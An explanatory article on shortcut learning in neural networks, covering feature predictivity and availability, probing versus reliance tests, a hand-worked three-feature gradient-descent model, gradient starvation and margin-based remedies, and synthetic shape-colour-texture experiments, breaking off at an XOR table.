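# Shortcut learning and feature availability: which input features neural networks rely on and which they learn to ignore

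## Features, shortcuts and invariance: the basic ideas

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights, and training adjusts these weights until the function's outputs match the labels on a collection of examples. Shortcut learning happens when the network solves this task using a property that merely accompanies the right answer instead of the property that makes the answer right. A network that has learned a shortcut can score well on examples from the same collection and then fail on examples from elsewhere. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's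 rate of pneumonia.

### One photograph, several features

Suppose someone trains a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds, using 500 photographs of each. A *feature* of a photograph is anything one can compute from its pixels, such as the shape of the bill, the colour of the background or the average brightness.

The bird itself is the *core feature*. It defines the task, and a duck remains a waterbird wherever it stands. The background is a *shortcut feature*. In this collection 450 of the 500 waterbirds appear over water and 450 of the 500 landbirds over land, because that is where photographers find them, but the pattern need not hold in a zoo or a garden. Many papers write "spurious feature" instead. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, treat the two terms as near-synonyms, with "spurious" more usual for accidents of a badly built dataset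 and "shortcut" for features that a model easily latches onto. Brightness, finally, is an *irrelevant feature*: it varies with the hour and the camera, in the same way for both kinds of bird. (Researchers have built a much-used set of images, Waterbirds, around the same pairing of bird and background.)

Now suppose the collector removes the 100 exceptions. Every remaining waterbird appears over water and every landbird over land, so the bird and the background each predict the label perfectly, which makes them *redundant features*. The background is still a shortcut because it would predict the wrong label for a duck on a lawn, but none of the 900 remaining photographs shows a mismatch like this.

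### Predictivity, availability, reliance

*Predictivity* is how often a feature, taken alone, indicates the correct training label. In the full collection, the bird has a predictivity of 1, the background 0.9, and brightness 0.5, which is the level of chance. For a feature with a numerical value z and labels y of −1 and +1, Hermann and colleagues write predictivity as the probability that y = sign(z).

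*Availability* is how easily a given network can extract and use a feature, regardless of how well the feature predicts. A background fills most of the frame, and telling blue from green probably takes less computation than telling one bird's bill from another's. If the only evidence that a feature is available were that networks use it, explaining that use by availability would be circular. Hermann and colleagues therefore manipulate availability directly, for example by enlarging an object in the picture.

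Both terms describe the situation before training, while *reliance* describes the trained network. Suppose the network's output is f(bird, background, brightness). Its reliance on the background is how much f changes when the background switches from water to land and the bird and brightness stay the same. If the output never changes, the network is *invariant* to the background.

Invariance is often the goal. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) gives the example of a tool that judges the sentiment of a text, whose output should not change when "Mexican" is replaced with "Indian" in a phrase about tasty food. But a network can also be invariant to features it should use. Geirhos and colleagues call this "excessive invariance" and note that image models can ignore almost every feature a person would use.

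### What training does

Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, works on a single number, the *loss*, which measures how far the outputs lie from the labels. For n examples xᵢ with labels yᵢ, and a network f with weights θ, the loss is an average:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where ℓ is the penalty on one example. The weights start out random. At each step the computer works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it:

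θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here ∇L(θ) is the list of slopes, one per weight, and η sets the step size. In practice the computer usually estimates the slopes from a small random batch of examples, which is called *stochastic* gradient descent.

The loss is calculated from outputs and labels, and no term in it distinguishes a bird from a lake. If the lake is easy to detect, weights that respond to water will soon lower the loss on 900 of the 1,000 photographs, and those photographs will then contribute little to the slopes. The 100 exceptions still move the weights towards the bird, but without them very little would. Geirhos and colleagues observe that cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, encourages networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor, and that stochastic gradient descent also biases them towards simple functions. The tendency of gradient-trained networks to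 fit simple functions of the input before, or instead of, complex ones is called *simplicity bias*.

### Why held-out accuracy does not settle the matter

Researchers usually test a network by setting aside a random part of the dataset, training on the rest, and measuring accuracy on the held-out part. The held-out data are then *independent and identically distributed* (i.i.d.) with the training data. This test can detect a network that has only memorised its examples, but not one that relies on a shortcut, because a random split leaves the same correlations in both parts.

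In the bird collection, a network that uses only the background will classify about 90 per cent of the held-out photographs correctly. A score of 98 per cent would show that the network uses something other than the background, but not how much it still relies on the background. If the two features are redundant, a network that uses only the bird and one that uses only the background will both score 100 per cent.

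Geirhos and colleagues built a toy version of this problem from pictures of stars and moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could tell them apart by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A plain, fully connected network learned position. It did very well on held-out pictures but no better than chance when the positions changed. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, could not have used position this way, so a feature's availability depends on the network as well as on the picture.

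In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many different predictors with equally good held-out performance. They found that networks trained by the same procedure with different random seeds could behave quite differently outside the training data. They distinguish this from a harder problem, in which the shortcut carries information that the rest of the input lacks. For example, a surgeon who draws ink marks around a skin lesion may use information that is absent from the image, so the most accurate predictor on held-out images has to use the ink. Choosing among networks by held-out accuracy then favours the shortcut.

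### What counts as a shortcut

Geirhos and colleagues, whose definition most later work cites, define shortcuts as decision rules that "perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to more challenging ...". They reach this definition by sorting rules according to the data on which they work. Some rules fail even on the training data, such as answering "star" whenever an image contains a white pixel. Overfitting rules work on the training examples but not on held-out ones. Shortcuts work on both but fail on *out-of-distribution* data, which differ systematically from the training data, whereas the intended rule works on all three.

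They concede that which rule counts as the intended one depends on the observer. Whether a feature is a shortcut therefore depends on the purpose. Someone who wanted to sort the same photographs by habitat would treat the background as the core feature and the bird as the shortcut.

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) report in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* that the field still has no single formal definition of a shortcut feature. Some authors define it by failure on shifted data, some by the lack of a causal link to the label, and some by how easily small adversarial changes to the input disrupt the feature. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, call a feature spurious if it carries information about the target during training that the core feature lacks, and carries no such information in deployment.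 This definition excludes the background in the 900 photographs without exceptions, because the bird already determines the label and the background adds no information. Yet a network might rely on the background entirely. It seems better to use the broader definition, in which a shortcut feature is any feature whose correlation with the label in training need not hold elsewhere.

### Behavioural tests

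Researchers can't tell from held-out accuracy alone which features a network relies on, so they run *behavioural tests*, in which they change the input and record the output. The simplest version changes one feature and keeps the others fixed, for example by showing the network the same duck on a lake and then on a lawn.

Tanaka and colleagues give an unusually clean example from outside image recognition. They trained a model to predict which of two search algorithms would do better on a given optimisation problem. Both algorithms use only the order of the problem's numerical values, so stretching the values unevenly while keeping their order doesn't change how the algorithms behave. But it reduced the model's R² (the share of variation in the target that its predictions account for) from 0.85 to 0.23. It is much harder to be sure that only one thing has changed in a photograph, because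 a pasted duck may keep its original outline and lighting.

The other version sets two features in conflict. An *incongruent example* is one in which the shortcut feature points to a different label from the core feature, such as a duck over a meadow. If a network labels this duck "landbird", it may have relied on the background, or the duck may simply have been hard to make out. With only two labels, the wrong answer matches the background in either case, so the error rate on ducks over water is needed for comparison. When a task has more possible answers, errors that match the shortcut can be counted separately from other errors. For example, *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), which studies robots that act on camera images and a verbal instruction, reports both how often the robot succeeds and how often it instead attempts the task that a visual cue suggests.

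*Worst-group accuracy* extends the idea to a whole dataset. Label and background together divide the 1,000 photographs into four groups, and worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the four groups' accuracies. A classifier that uses only the background gets 90 per cent of all the photographs right, but none of the waterbirds over land.

### Internal tests

A network's behaviour shows whether a feature affects the output, but not what happens to the feature inside the network. Each layer computes a new set of numbers, its *activations*, from those of the layer before. In an *internal test*, a researcher freezes the trained network, records one layer's activations for many inputs, and trains a small separate classifier, a *probe*, to recover the feature from them. The probe's accuracy is the feature's *decodability* at that layer. Even a network with random weights preserves much of the information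 in an image, so the feature's decodability in an untrained network is the baseline. If training lowers decodability below this baseline, the feature has been *suppressed*.

Invariance can hold in a layer's activations or only in the network's output. If a layer's activations stay the same as brightness changes, so does everything the network computes from that layer alone. But the output can be invariant even when the activations are not. Suppose the last layer has two activations, h₁ for the bird and h₂ for brightness, and the output is 1·h₁ + 0·h₂. The output is invariant to brightness, but a probe can still decode brightness from h₂ without error.

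Trained networks keep information they don't need. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to decide whether two strings of letters begin with the same letter, a or b. They inserted a letter c somewhere after the first character in a random half of the strings, so it had no bearing on the answer. A probe could still detect which strings contained a c, with accuracy well above chance. Smaller networks retained less of this information and did the task about as well, which suggests that spare capacity is partly responsible.

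High decodability therefore doesn't show that a network relies on a feature. Showing reliance requires changing the activations and checking whether the output changes, as Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decodability is Not Causality*. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) uses a separate term, "steerability", for signals that pass this test. The share of variance a feature explains in the activations is also a poor guide to reliance. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe a network that computed an easy feature and a hard one equally reliably, although the easy one accounted for over half the variance in a late layer and the hard one for about a twentieth.

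Ravichander and colleagues think that a probe's failure to find a feature can tell us more than its success. That is reasonable when the question is whether the network relies on the feature, but it is weaker evidence that the network has erased the feature, because the probe may only have been too simple to find it. Most probes are linear, meaning that they take a weighted sum of the activations, and *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) points out that a linear probe can miss a feature that is present if the network stores several features along overlapping directions.

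### The puzzle

Which features a network uses depends on more than how well they predict the label. If predictiveness were all that mattered, the network would rely on the most predictive features and become invariant to everything else, and we could tell which features it would use from the training data alone.

Both halves of that prediction sometimes fail. Hermann and colleagues found networks that preferred a more available feature to a more predictive one. Predictivity gives no reason to choose between redundant features, yet the network in the star-and-moon example relied on position. Networks also don't always discard irrelevant features, since the letter c left a trace inside the network. Irrelevant features can even drive the output. Li and colleagues recall that large image networks can fit random labels with zero error, and every feature is irrelevant to random labels. When a network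 ignores a feature, we therefore need to find out whether it has erased the feature or merely doesn't use it, and whether it should have used it.

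## A three-feature linear model worked by hand

The puzzle arises even in a network small enough that its training can be worked out by hand. The network has three inputs and no hidden layers. Each label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the core feature equals y. The shortcut feature is 4a, where a is +1 or −1 and agrees with y in 90 per cent of examples. The irrelevant feature is 4b, where a fair coin toss sets b to +1 or −1. In the bird collection, y stands for the bird, a for the background and b for the brightness.

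The factor of 4 represents availability. It doesn't change the shortcut's predictivity, but a given weight changes the output four times as much on the shortcut as on the core feature.

The network multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results: f = w₁y + w₂(4a) + w₃(4b). The weights are awkward to compare because the inputs have different scales, so it is easier to follow each feature's contribution to the output, C = w₁, S = 4w₂ and N = 4w₃. Then

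f = Cy + Sa + Nb

Switching a from +1 to −1 changes the output by 2S, so the size of S measures how much the network relies on the shortcut. The sizes of C and N measure its reliance on the other two features.

### Deriving the equations

Take the squared loss, ½(y − f)², averaged over an unlimited supply of examples. If the steps of gradient descent are very small, each weight changes smoothly, at a rate equal to the average of the error times the weight's input:

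dw/dt = average of (y − f)x

Since y, a and b are always +1 or −1, their squares are 1. The average of ya is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the averages of yb and ab are 0. For the core feature, the average of (y − Cy − Sa − Nb)y is therefore 1 − C − 0.8S. For the shortcut, the input 4a brings in one factor of 4, and S = 4w₂ brings in another. The same happens with N. The result is

C′ = 1 − C − 0.8S

S′ = 16(0.8 − 0.8C − S)

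N′ = −16N

where the prime marks a rate of change. Time here is the number of steps multiplied by the step size, so with a step size of 0.01 one unit of time is 100 steps.

*Position* (2025), a paper on simple linear models of training, derives the general rule behind the third equation. When features are uncorrelated, each weight approaches its target at a rate equal to the average square of its feature. The irrelevant feature has an average square of 16, and its weight has a target of zero. The core feature and the shortcut are correlated, so their equations are coupled.

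### The shortcut rises first

Suppose C and S start at 0, and N happens to start at 0.5.

| Time | C (core) | S (shortcut) | N (irrelevant) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.61 | 0.10 |
| 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.71 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

At the start, C grows at a rate of 1 and S at a rate of 16 × 0.8 = 12.8. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, prove a similar condition for very wide networks. Such a network learns the shortcut first if the shortcut's strength times 2α − 1 exceeds the core feature's strength, where α is the share of examples in which the shortcut agrees with the label. With the squared scales as strengths, the condition holds here because 12.8 exceeds 1.

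The shortcut's contribution, S, peaks at 0.71, while the core feature's contribution, C, is still small. On an incongruent example, the output is (C − S)y, apart from a small contribution from N. S exceeds C until about t = 1.6, so the network gets these examples wrong until then.

The shortcut also slows the learning of the core feature, because it removes much of the error that would otherwise drive the core weight up. S quickly settles close to 0.8(1 − C), the value at which S′ = 0. Substituting this into the first equation gives C′ ≈ 0.36(1 − C), whereas without a shortcut it would be 1 − C. (The exact rate is 0.346, because S lags slightly.) With the shortcut, C takes 1.9 units of time to reach one half, instead of 0.7.

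The shortcut fades because the incongruent examples, though outnumbered nine to one, have the larger total error. At t = 1 a congruent example has an error of 1 − C − S = 0.12, and an incongruent one has an error of 1 − C + S = 1.23. Nine congruent errors add up to only about 1.1, less than the one incongruent error, so S falls. It keeps falling until C = 1 and S = 0, where every error is zero.

This good outcome requires a core feature that is never wrong. If the core feature agreed with the label in only 95 per cent of examples, and its errors were independent of the shortcut's, training would end at about C = 0.67 and S = 0.32, because the shortcut would carry information that the core feature lacks.

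It also needs the incongruent examples. If a always equals y, the 0.8s become 1s and S′ is always 16 times C′. Starting from zero, training stops at S = 16/17 ≈ 0.94 and C = 1/17 ≈ 0.06. The redundant features contribute in proportion to the squares of their scales, so the network would get every duck on a lawn wrong.

With the 90 per cent shortcut, by contrast, the scale affects only how long the model temporarily relies on the shortcut. Hermann and colleagues show that availability has more than this temporary effect in networks with a hidden layer of ReLUs (units that output zero for negative inputs). If the core feature needs nonlinear computation, the network can favour the shortcut for even longer. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves this for one such case.

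### Why the irrelevant feature loses its influence

Written out in terms of the three contributions, the average loss is

L = ½[(1 − C)² − 1.6(1 − C)S + S² + N²]

The shortcut's weight appears in a term that can lower the loss, but N, the weight on the irrelevant feature, appears only as N², so any nonzero N raises the loss. The irrelevant feature pushes the output up on half of the waterbirds and half of the landbirds, and down on the others. If the rest of the network outputs 0 and N is 0.5, half the errors shrink from 1 to 0.5 and half grow from 1 to 1.5. The average squared error rises from 1 to 1.25 because the increase on one half of the examples is larger than the decrease on the other.

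So the loss needs no explicit signal that brightness is irrelevant. N decays as e^(−16t) and has lost 99 per cent of its initial value by t = 0.29. If the irrelevant feature had a scale of 1, like the core feature, this would take until t = 4.6. A large scale therefore speeds up both learning a correlated feature and unlearning an irrelevant one. In this model, a conspicuous feature unrelated to the label is the easiest to unlearn, because even a small weight on it produces large errors.

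### The same rule in animal learning

Psychologists know this update as the Rescorla-Wagner rule, a model of how animals learn that a cue such as a light predicts an outcome such as food. Fixman, Abati and colleagues (2026), in *PALMS*, a simulator for models of this kind, give it as

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

Here V is the strength of one cue, α and β are the saliences of the cue and the outcome, λ is the maximum strength the outcome can support, and the sum runs over all the cues present. These cues share the error in the brackets, just as the features share y − f. This produces *blocking*. If a light already predicts food perfectly and a tone is then added, the error is zero and the animal learns little about the tone.

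The rule doesn't explain *learned irrelevance*, in which an animal is slower to learn about a cue that was previously uninformative. After uninformative training, V is near zero and α hasn't changed, so the animal should learn about the cue as quickly as if it were new. In the three-feature model, too, the rate is still 16 after N has vanished. Explaining the slower learning requires a model like Nicholas Mackintosh's attention model, in which α itself changes. In the version that Fixman and colleagues implement, α falls when a cue predicts the outcome less well than the other cues together, so the animal starts the second phase with a lower learning rate. Plain gradient descent on a linear model has no counterpart to this change in α.

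### A feature that never varies

The argument for ignoring brightness relied on brightness varying. Suppose instead that the collector takes every photograph at noon, so that this feature is always +1, and that the network has a *bias*, a constant that training can adjust like any weight. Call the feature's contribution K and the bias B. Every output now contains K + B, and with balanced labels both change at the same rate:

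K′ = B′ = −(K + B)

Training doesn't change K − B. If K starts at 0.5 and B at 0, training ends at K = 0.25 and B = −0.25. The two cancel on every training photograph, so the loss can't fall any further and K keeps half its initial value. At dusk, when the feature switches to −1, the output shifts by 0.5.

A larger scale helps here as well. At scale 4, only 1/17 of the initial contribution survives, because most of the adjustment happens in the feature's own weight. Without a bias, K would decay to zero. But in general, gradient descent can't separate a feature from a constant unless the feature varies in the training data, and training doesn't teach a network to ignore a change that never occurs in that data.

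Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, tested a real image classifier. They drew a line in one colour channel of every training image, whatever its label, and made the line brighter in the test images, as a faulty camera might. Accuracy dropped by 27 per cent or more. They attribute the drop to the line being mixed with useful pixels in the same channel, a different mechanism from a leftover initial weight. But in both cases the feature was uninformative about the label and the network was not invariant to it.

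### Too few examples

The average of yb is zero only over unlimited examples. In a sample of 100, it will typically differ from zero by about 0.1, so brightness will appear slightly predictive of the label. With one irrelevant feature, this does little harm. N moves towards a small value while error remains, then returns to zero as the model comes to rely on the core feature.

Many irrelevant features together can fit much of the variation in the labels. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, analyse a model with squared loss, a perfectly predictive core feature of small scale ε, and d irrelevant features that vary at random. (*Grokking* is when a network fits its training data early but generalises only much later.) One set of their experiments used 400 examples and 360 irrelevant features. That many random features can account for about 90 per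 cent of the variation in 400 labels by chance.

Training then has a fast phase and a slow one. The weights on the irrelevant features quickly fit as much as they can, and training accuracy can already be high at this point. The weight on the core feature grows more slowly, by fitting the remaining error. This takes a time of order 1/(εq), where q is the share of the variation that the irrelevant features can't fit. As the core weight grows, the irrelevant weights shrink again. If d exceeds the number of examples, the irrelevant features can fit every label, so q is zero. In that case, test accuracy stays at chance in the limit of a very weak core feature that Gning and Dohmatob study.

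*Weight decay*, a penalty on large weights, can make shortcut learning worse. The core feature has a small scale, so it needs large weights and is penalized heavily. In this model, the core feature's contribution ends at zero whenever the penalty strength is at least εq. With 360 irrelevant features and ε = 0.01, a penalty strength of only 0.001 was enough.

### Cross-entropy and gradient starvation

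Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy instead of squared loss. For two classes, cross-entropy is ln(1 + e^(−m)), where the *margin* m = yf is positive when the answer is right. An example's contribution to the weight update is proportional to 1/(1 + e^m), which is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and about 0.007 at a margin of 5, so examples with large margins barely affect the weights. Squared loss pulls an output back once it has passed its target, but cross-entropy doesn't, because it has no target value.

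A shortcut that fits most examples can thus deprive other features of gradient, and Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, turn this into a definition. They study networks so wide that the output is nearly a linear function of the weights, ŷ = Φθ. They multiply each row of Φ by its example's label and split the resulting matrix into independent directions:

YΦ = UDVᵀ

Each direction in V is a "feature". Its strength s_j is the jth entry on the diagonal of D, and U records how much of it each example contains. The network's response to the features is z = UᵀYŷ. Feature i *starves* feature j if

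dz_j*/d(s_i²) < 0

where the star marks the end of training. In other words, making feature i stronger leaves the network responding less to feature j, although feature j itself hasn't changed.

The theorem in *Gradient Starvation* covers two features that overlap slightly across examples, with cross-entropy loss and weight decay. Whenever one feature is stronger, it starves the other. In an example on a web page of the same name, the weaker feature's strength stays at 2 while the stronger one's rises from 2 to 8. The network learns the stronger feature faster, and its response to the weaker one fails to develop. This looks a lot like blocking. The features here are mathematical directions, which need not correspond to anything like "background" or "bird".

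This analysis leads to a remedy called *spectral decoupling*, which replaces weight decay with a penalty on the squared outputs, (λ/2)‖ŷ‖². The equations for the different examples then separate, and the strong feature no longer holds back learning of the weak one. Pezeshki and colleagues tested it on coloured handwritten digits whose colour mostly matched the label in training and mostly contradicted it in the test. Accuracy rose from 23.7 to 68.4 per cent. The network still responded to colour, since it scored 9.4 per cent when the digits were blank and only colour remained, the same as the ordinary network. But it had also learned shape and was less confident about colour.

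This evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers acknowledge that they used the test data to choose the settings. Also, a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so shape could predict at most 75 per cent of them, while colour predicted 80 to 90 per cent in training. Any accurate predictor would therefore have used colour, even without starvation.

### Does the core feature win in the end?

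Shrinking gradients slow the learning of the core feature but don't by themselves prevent it. Nagarajan and colleagues analyse the core feature and the shortcut without any irrelevant features, using the exponential loss e^(−m), which behaves like cross-entropy at large margins. If the shortcut matches the label in 90 per cent of examples, the gradients on S from the congruent and incongruent examples cancel when 0.9e^(−S) = 0.1e^(S), which gives S = ½ ln 9 ≈ 1.10. S rises to this value and stays there, while C keeps growing, but only logarithmically with time.

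With the shortcut at scale 4, C rises from about 6.4 at t = 1,000 to 13.3 at t = 1,000,000, and the shortcut's contribution falls from 17 per cent of the core feature's to 8 per cent. A thousand times more training therefore only halves this ratio. Reliance on the shortcut depends on S alone and never falls. Still, the model classifies the incongruent examples correctly fairly early, once C passes 1.10.

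To check that the imbalance itself matters in real networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of a set of images, with a shortcut that matched the label in one and contradicted it in the other. They duplicated the matching copy until it outnumbered the other ten to one. The duplicates added no new images, yet networks trained on the enlarged set relied more on the shortcut.

The network keeps relying on the shortcut over the core feature only if it can fit the incongruent examples some other way, such as by using irrelevant features. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Pitfalls of Memorization* with a 90 per cent shortcut at scale 5. When the inputs contained only the core feature and the shortcut, the model learned the shortcut first and then moved to the core feature. When they added random features specific to each example, the model used these to memorise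 the incongruent training examples, kept the shortcut for everything else, and failed on new incongruent examples.

### The margin argument and a remedy

In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) use a known property of cross-entropy to explain why gradient descent prefers this patchwork to one feature that is always right. When a linear model can classify all its training examples correctly, gradient descent on this loss converges to the direction of the *max-margin* solution, which has the smallest sum of squares among all weights that give every example a margin of at least 1.

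Using the core feature alone takes one weight of 1, so the sum of squared weights is 1. Suppose that the shortcut has scale 10, that there are 1,000 irrelevant features, and that 10 training examples are incongruent. A weight of 0.1 on the shortcut gives the congruent examples a margin of 1 and contributes 0.01 to the sum of squared weights. It leaves the incongruent examples at −1, so their margins must rise by 2. Each has a nearly unique pattern of irrelevant features, and small weights spread over these patterns provide the increase while adding about 2² × 10/1,000 = 0.04, for a total of 0.05. Interference between the patterns raises this total but leaves it well below 1.

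Puli and colleagues prove that when the incongruent examples are few enough, the irrelevant features numerous enough and the shortcut's scale large enough, the max-margin solution relies more on the shortcut than on the core feature, with high probability. Its accuracy on new incongruent examples is then no better than chance. In their experiment, a linear model with 300 inputs classified all 1,000 training examples correctly, but scored below 40 per cent on a test set in which the shortcut was wrong nine times out of ten. The final training loss was about a billionth, so training hadn't stalled. The model also had fewer weights than training examples, which rules out the common explanation that shortcut learning comes from having too many weights.

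They also argue that the theory in *Gradient Starvation* can't explain this case, since the data violate one of its assumptions. Spectral decoupling still cures the problem, and they argue that it does so by evening out the margins. A model that relies on the shortcut has large margins on congruent examples and small ones on incongruent examples, while the core feature gives all of them the same margin. They prove that if a linear model has fewer weights than examples and every training margin is equal, it must use the core feature alone. The three-feature model recovered under squared loss because that loss is zero only when every margin is 1, so minimizing it pushes the margins to be equal.

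The two accounts seem largely compatible. The starvation account describes how the gradient for the core feature shrinks, and the margin argument identifies the solution that training approaches. But the margin argument better predicts when the shortcut survives unlimited training.

The remedy is a family of losses, including spectral decoupling, that fall as the margin grows to some threshold and rise beyond it. Puli and colleagues tried four of these losses on standard datasets. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which gender is a shortcut for hair colour, worst-group accuracy rose from 72.8 per cent with cross-entropy to between 79.4 and 82.8 per cent. On CivilComments, where mentions of demographic groups are a shortcut for toxicity, it rose from 60.1 per cent to between 67.8 and 69.9 per cent. These figures are averages of two runs, and the cross-entropy result on CelebA varied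 by 9 points.

Pezeshki and colleagues reported a worst-group accuracy of 40.35 per cent for cross-entropy on CelebA, against 83.24 with their penalty. Much of that gap disappears when cross-entropy is trained with a well-chosen step size and weight decay. Puli and colleagues think this tuning may limit the margins in a similar way. Their uniqueness proof doesn't extend to these networks, which have far more weights than examples and can reach equal margins in many ways, so only the experiments support the remedy there.

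## Shape, colour and texture in synthetic images

In the three-feature model, the shortcut was more available than the core feature because it had a scale of 4. No one sets such a scale for a deep network that works on images, so researchers have to measure availability another way. They can, for instance, test which features are already easy to decode from an untrained network with random weights. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, did this both before and after training. They generated their own images so they could control exactly how each feature related to the label.

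### The images and the decoders

Each image in their main set, Trifeature, shows one object with one of ten shapes, one of ten colours and one of ten textures. *What to align in multimodal contrastive learning?* (2024), which reuses the images, lists solid, stripes and grid among the textures. A program tilts the shape by up to 45 degrees, puts it at a random place in the frame and rotates the texture separately. The set has 100 versions of each of the 1,000 combinations, or 100,000 images in total.

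Hermann and Lampinen trained each network on seven values of each feature and held back the other three. A network learning colour therefore had to classify the colours of shapes that were not in its training set. The first training sets contained 3,430 images, about ten for each of the 343 combinations of values. The three features were uncorrelated in these sets, so shape and texture were irrelevant when colour was the label.

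A smaller set uses Navon figures, which come from psychology studies of whether people see the whole before its parts. Each figure is a large letter made of small copies of another letter, such as an H made of Ts. The large letter counts as the shape and the small one as the texture.

The networks were AlexNet and ResNet-50, two widely used convolutional networks. AlexNet ends in several fully connected layers, which Hermann and Lampinen narrowed to 29 units each for Trifeature. ResNet-50 is deeper and has connections that carry a layer's input past that layer.

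To measure decodability, they trained linear probes, or decoders, to classify shape, colour or texture from the activations of an upper layer. Chance accuracy was 1/7 (14.3 per cent) on Trifeature and 1/23 (4.3 per cent) on the Navon letters. They always trained the decoders on images with uncorrelated features, even when the network had learned from correlated ones, so that a decoder could not score well on shape by using colour.

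### Before and after training on one feature

Colour, shape and texture were all decodable well above chance from networks with random weights. In both networks, colour was the most decodable and texture the least. Colour was perfectly decodable from AlexNet's last convolutional layer. On the Navon images, decoding accuracy from the same layer was over 60 per cent for both the large and the small letter. Decodability fell in the fully connected layers.

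It makes sense that colour came first, because any single pixel of the object shows its colour, while recognising an outline means combining distant parts of the image. But the size of the area needed to identify a feature can't explain the whole ranking, because texture came last even though a patch of 10 by 10 pixels is enough to tell the textures apart.

Training raised the decodability of the target feature wherever it wasn't already at its ceiling. The other features became less decodable than they had been in the untrained network, though they stayed above chance. In the three-feature model, the irrelevant feature only lost its weight in the output. Here the layers before the output changed as well, so these networks had partly erased the features they ignored. (Whether networks compress irrelevant information in general is disputed.)

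Some of this suppression might come from the narrow layers, since 29 units leave little room for anything the task doesn't need. But suppression also occurred in ResNet-50, which the researchers hadn't narrowed. A more serious limitation is that the decoders were linear, and linear decoders can miss information that is still there, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out. For the images, then, suppression means only that a feature became harder to decode linearly.

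### When two features predict the label equally well

Next, Hermann and Lampinen made two features redundant with each other. In one version, each shape had its own colour, so triangles might always be red and trapezoids always orange. In another, shape and texture were paired in the same way. In each version, the remaining feature was irrelevant.

When shape and colour were paired, colour could be decoded almost perfectly from AlexNet, and shape much less accurately. In two of the three layers tested, shape was less decodable than in the untrained network, even though it predicted every label. When shape and texture were paired, shape was much easier to decode, and texture fell below its untrained level in the last convolutional layer. In ResNet-50, too, colour was more decodable than shape, and shape more decodable than texture.

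In these networks, a perfectly predictive feature could end up less decodable than it was at the start of training, so a feature can be suppressed even when it is relevant to the label. In the linear model, the less available of two redundant features also ended with a small contribution, but that contribution never shrank during training.

In each pair, the trained network relied more on the feature that was more decodable before training. Hermann and Lampinen therefore suggest examining the untrained network to predict, with little compute, which features a trained one might use. The approach is attractive because it measures availability without first observing which features the network relies on.

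But the image evidence for it is thin. It consists of two pairs of features, and Hermann and Lampinen used decodability to judge which feature dominated. They didn't test reliance by showing the networks, say, a square in the triangle's colour. The two measures can give different results. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports that in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, shape was more decodable than texture (77.9 against 65.6 per cent), although the network classified mainly by texture.

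The prediction also requires that some features be easier to decode than others before training. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* describes a simulation in which a linear decoder recovered two hidden variables almost perfectly from a random network only about 100 units wide. If every feature can be decoded with nearly 100 per cent accuracy before training, decodability can't be used to rank them.

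### A feature that is only correlated

A shortcut usually matches the label most of the time, so Hermann and Lampinen also varied how often a second feature matched the one that defined the label. The probability of a match ranged from 0.1, which meant no correlation, to 0.9. At 0.5, for example, half the triangles would be red and the rest would each be a random other colour.

The second feature mostly did not become more decodable as the correlation grew, contrary to what the researchers expected. Its decodability stayed at the untrained level or fell below it, and the size of the drop hardly changed with the correlation. The feature became slightly more decodable than before training only at a correlation of 0.9.

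This agrees with the end state of the three-feature model, where the shortcut's contribution fell to zero because the core feature was always right. It also limits what we can infer about the training data from a probe. If colour is hard to decode, it may still have been correlated with the label, since a match of 0.7 could make colour about as hard to decode as no correlation would.

### An easy feature against a reliable one

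In the correlated images, one feature always predicted the label correctly. Hermann and Lampinen then tested what happens when neither feature is always correct, using strings of 32 bits instead of images. The first 16 bits carried an easy feature, which a weighted sum of the bits can extract. The other 16 carried a hard one, the exclusive or (XOR) of two bits, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1.

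| A | B | A or B | A and B | A XOR B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

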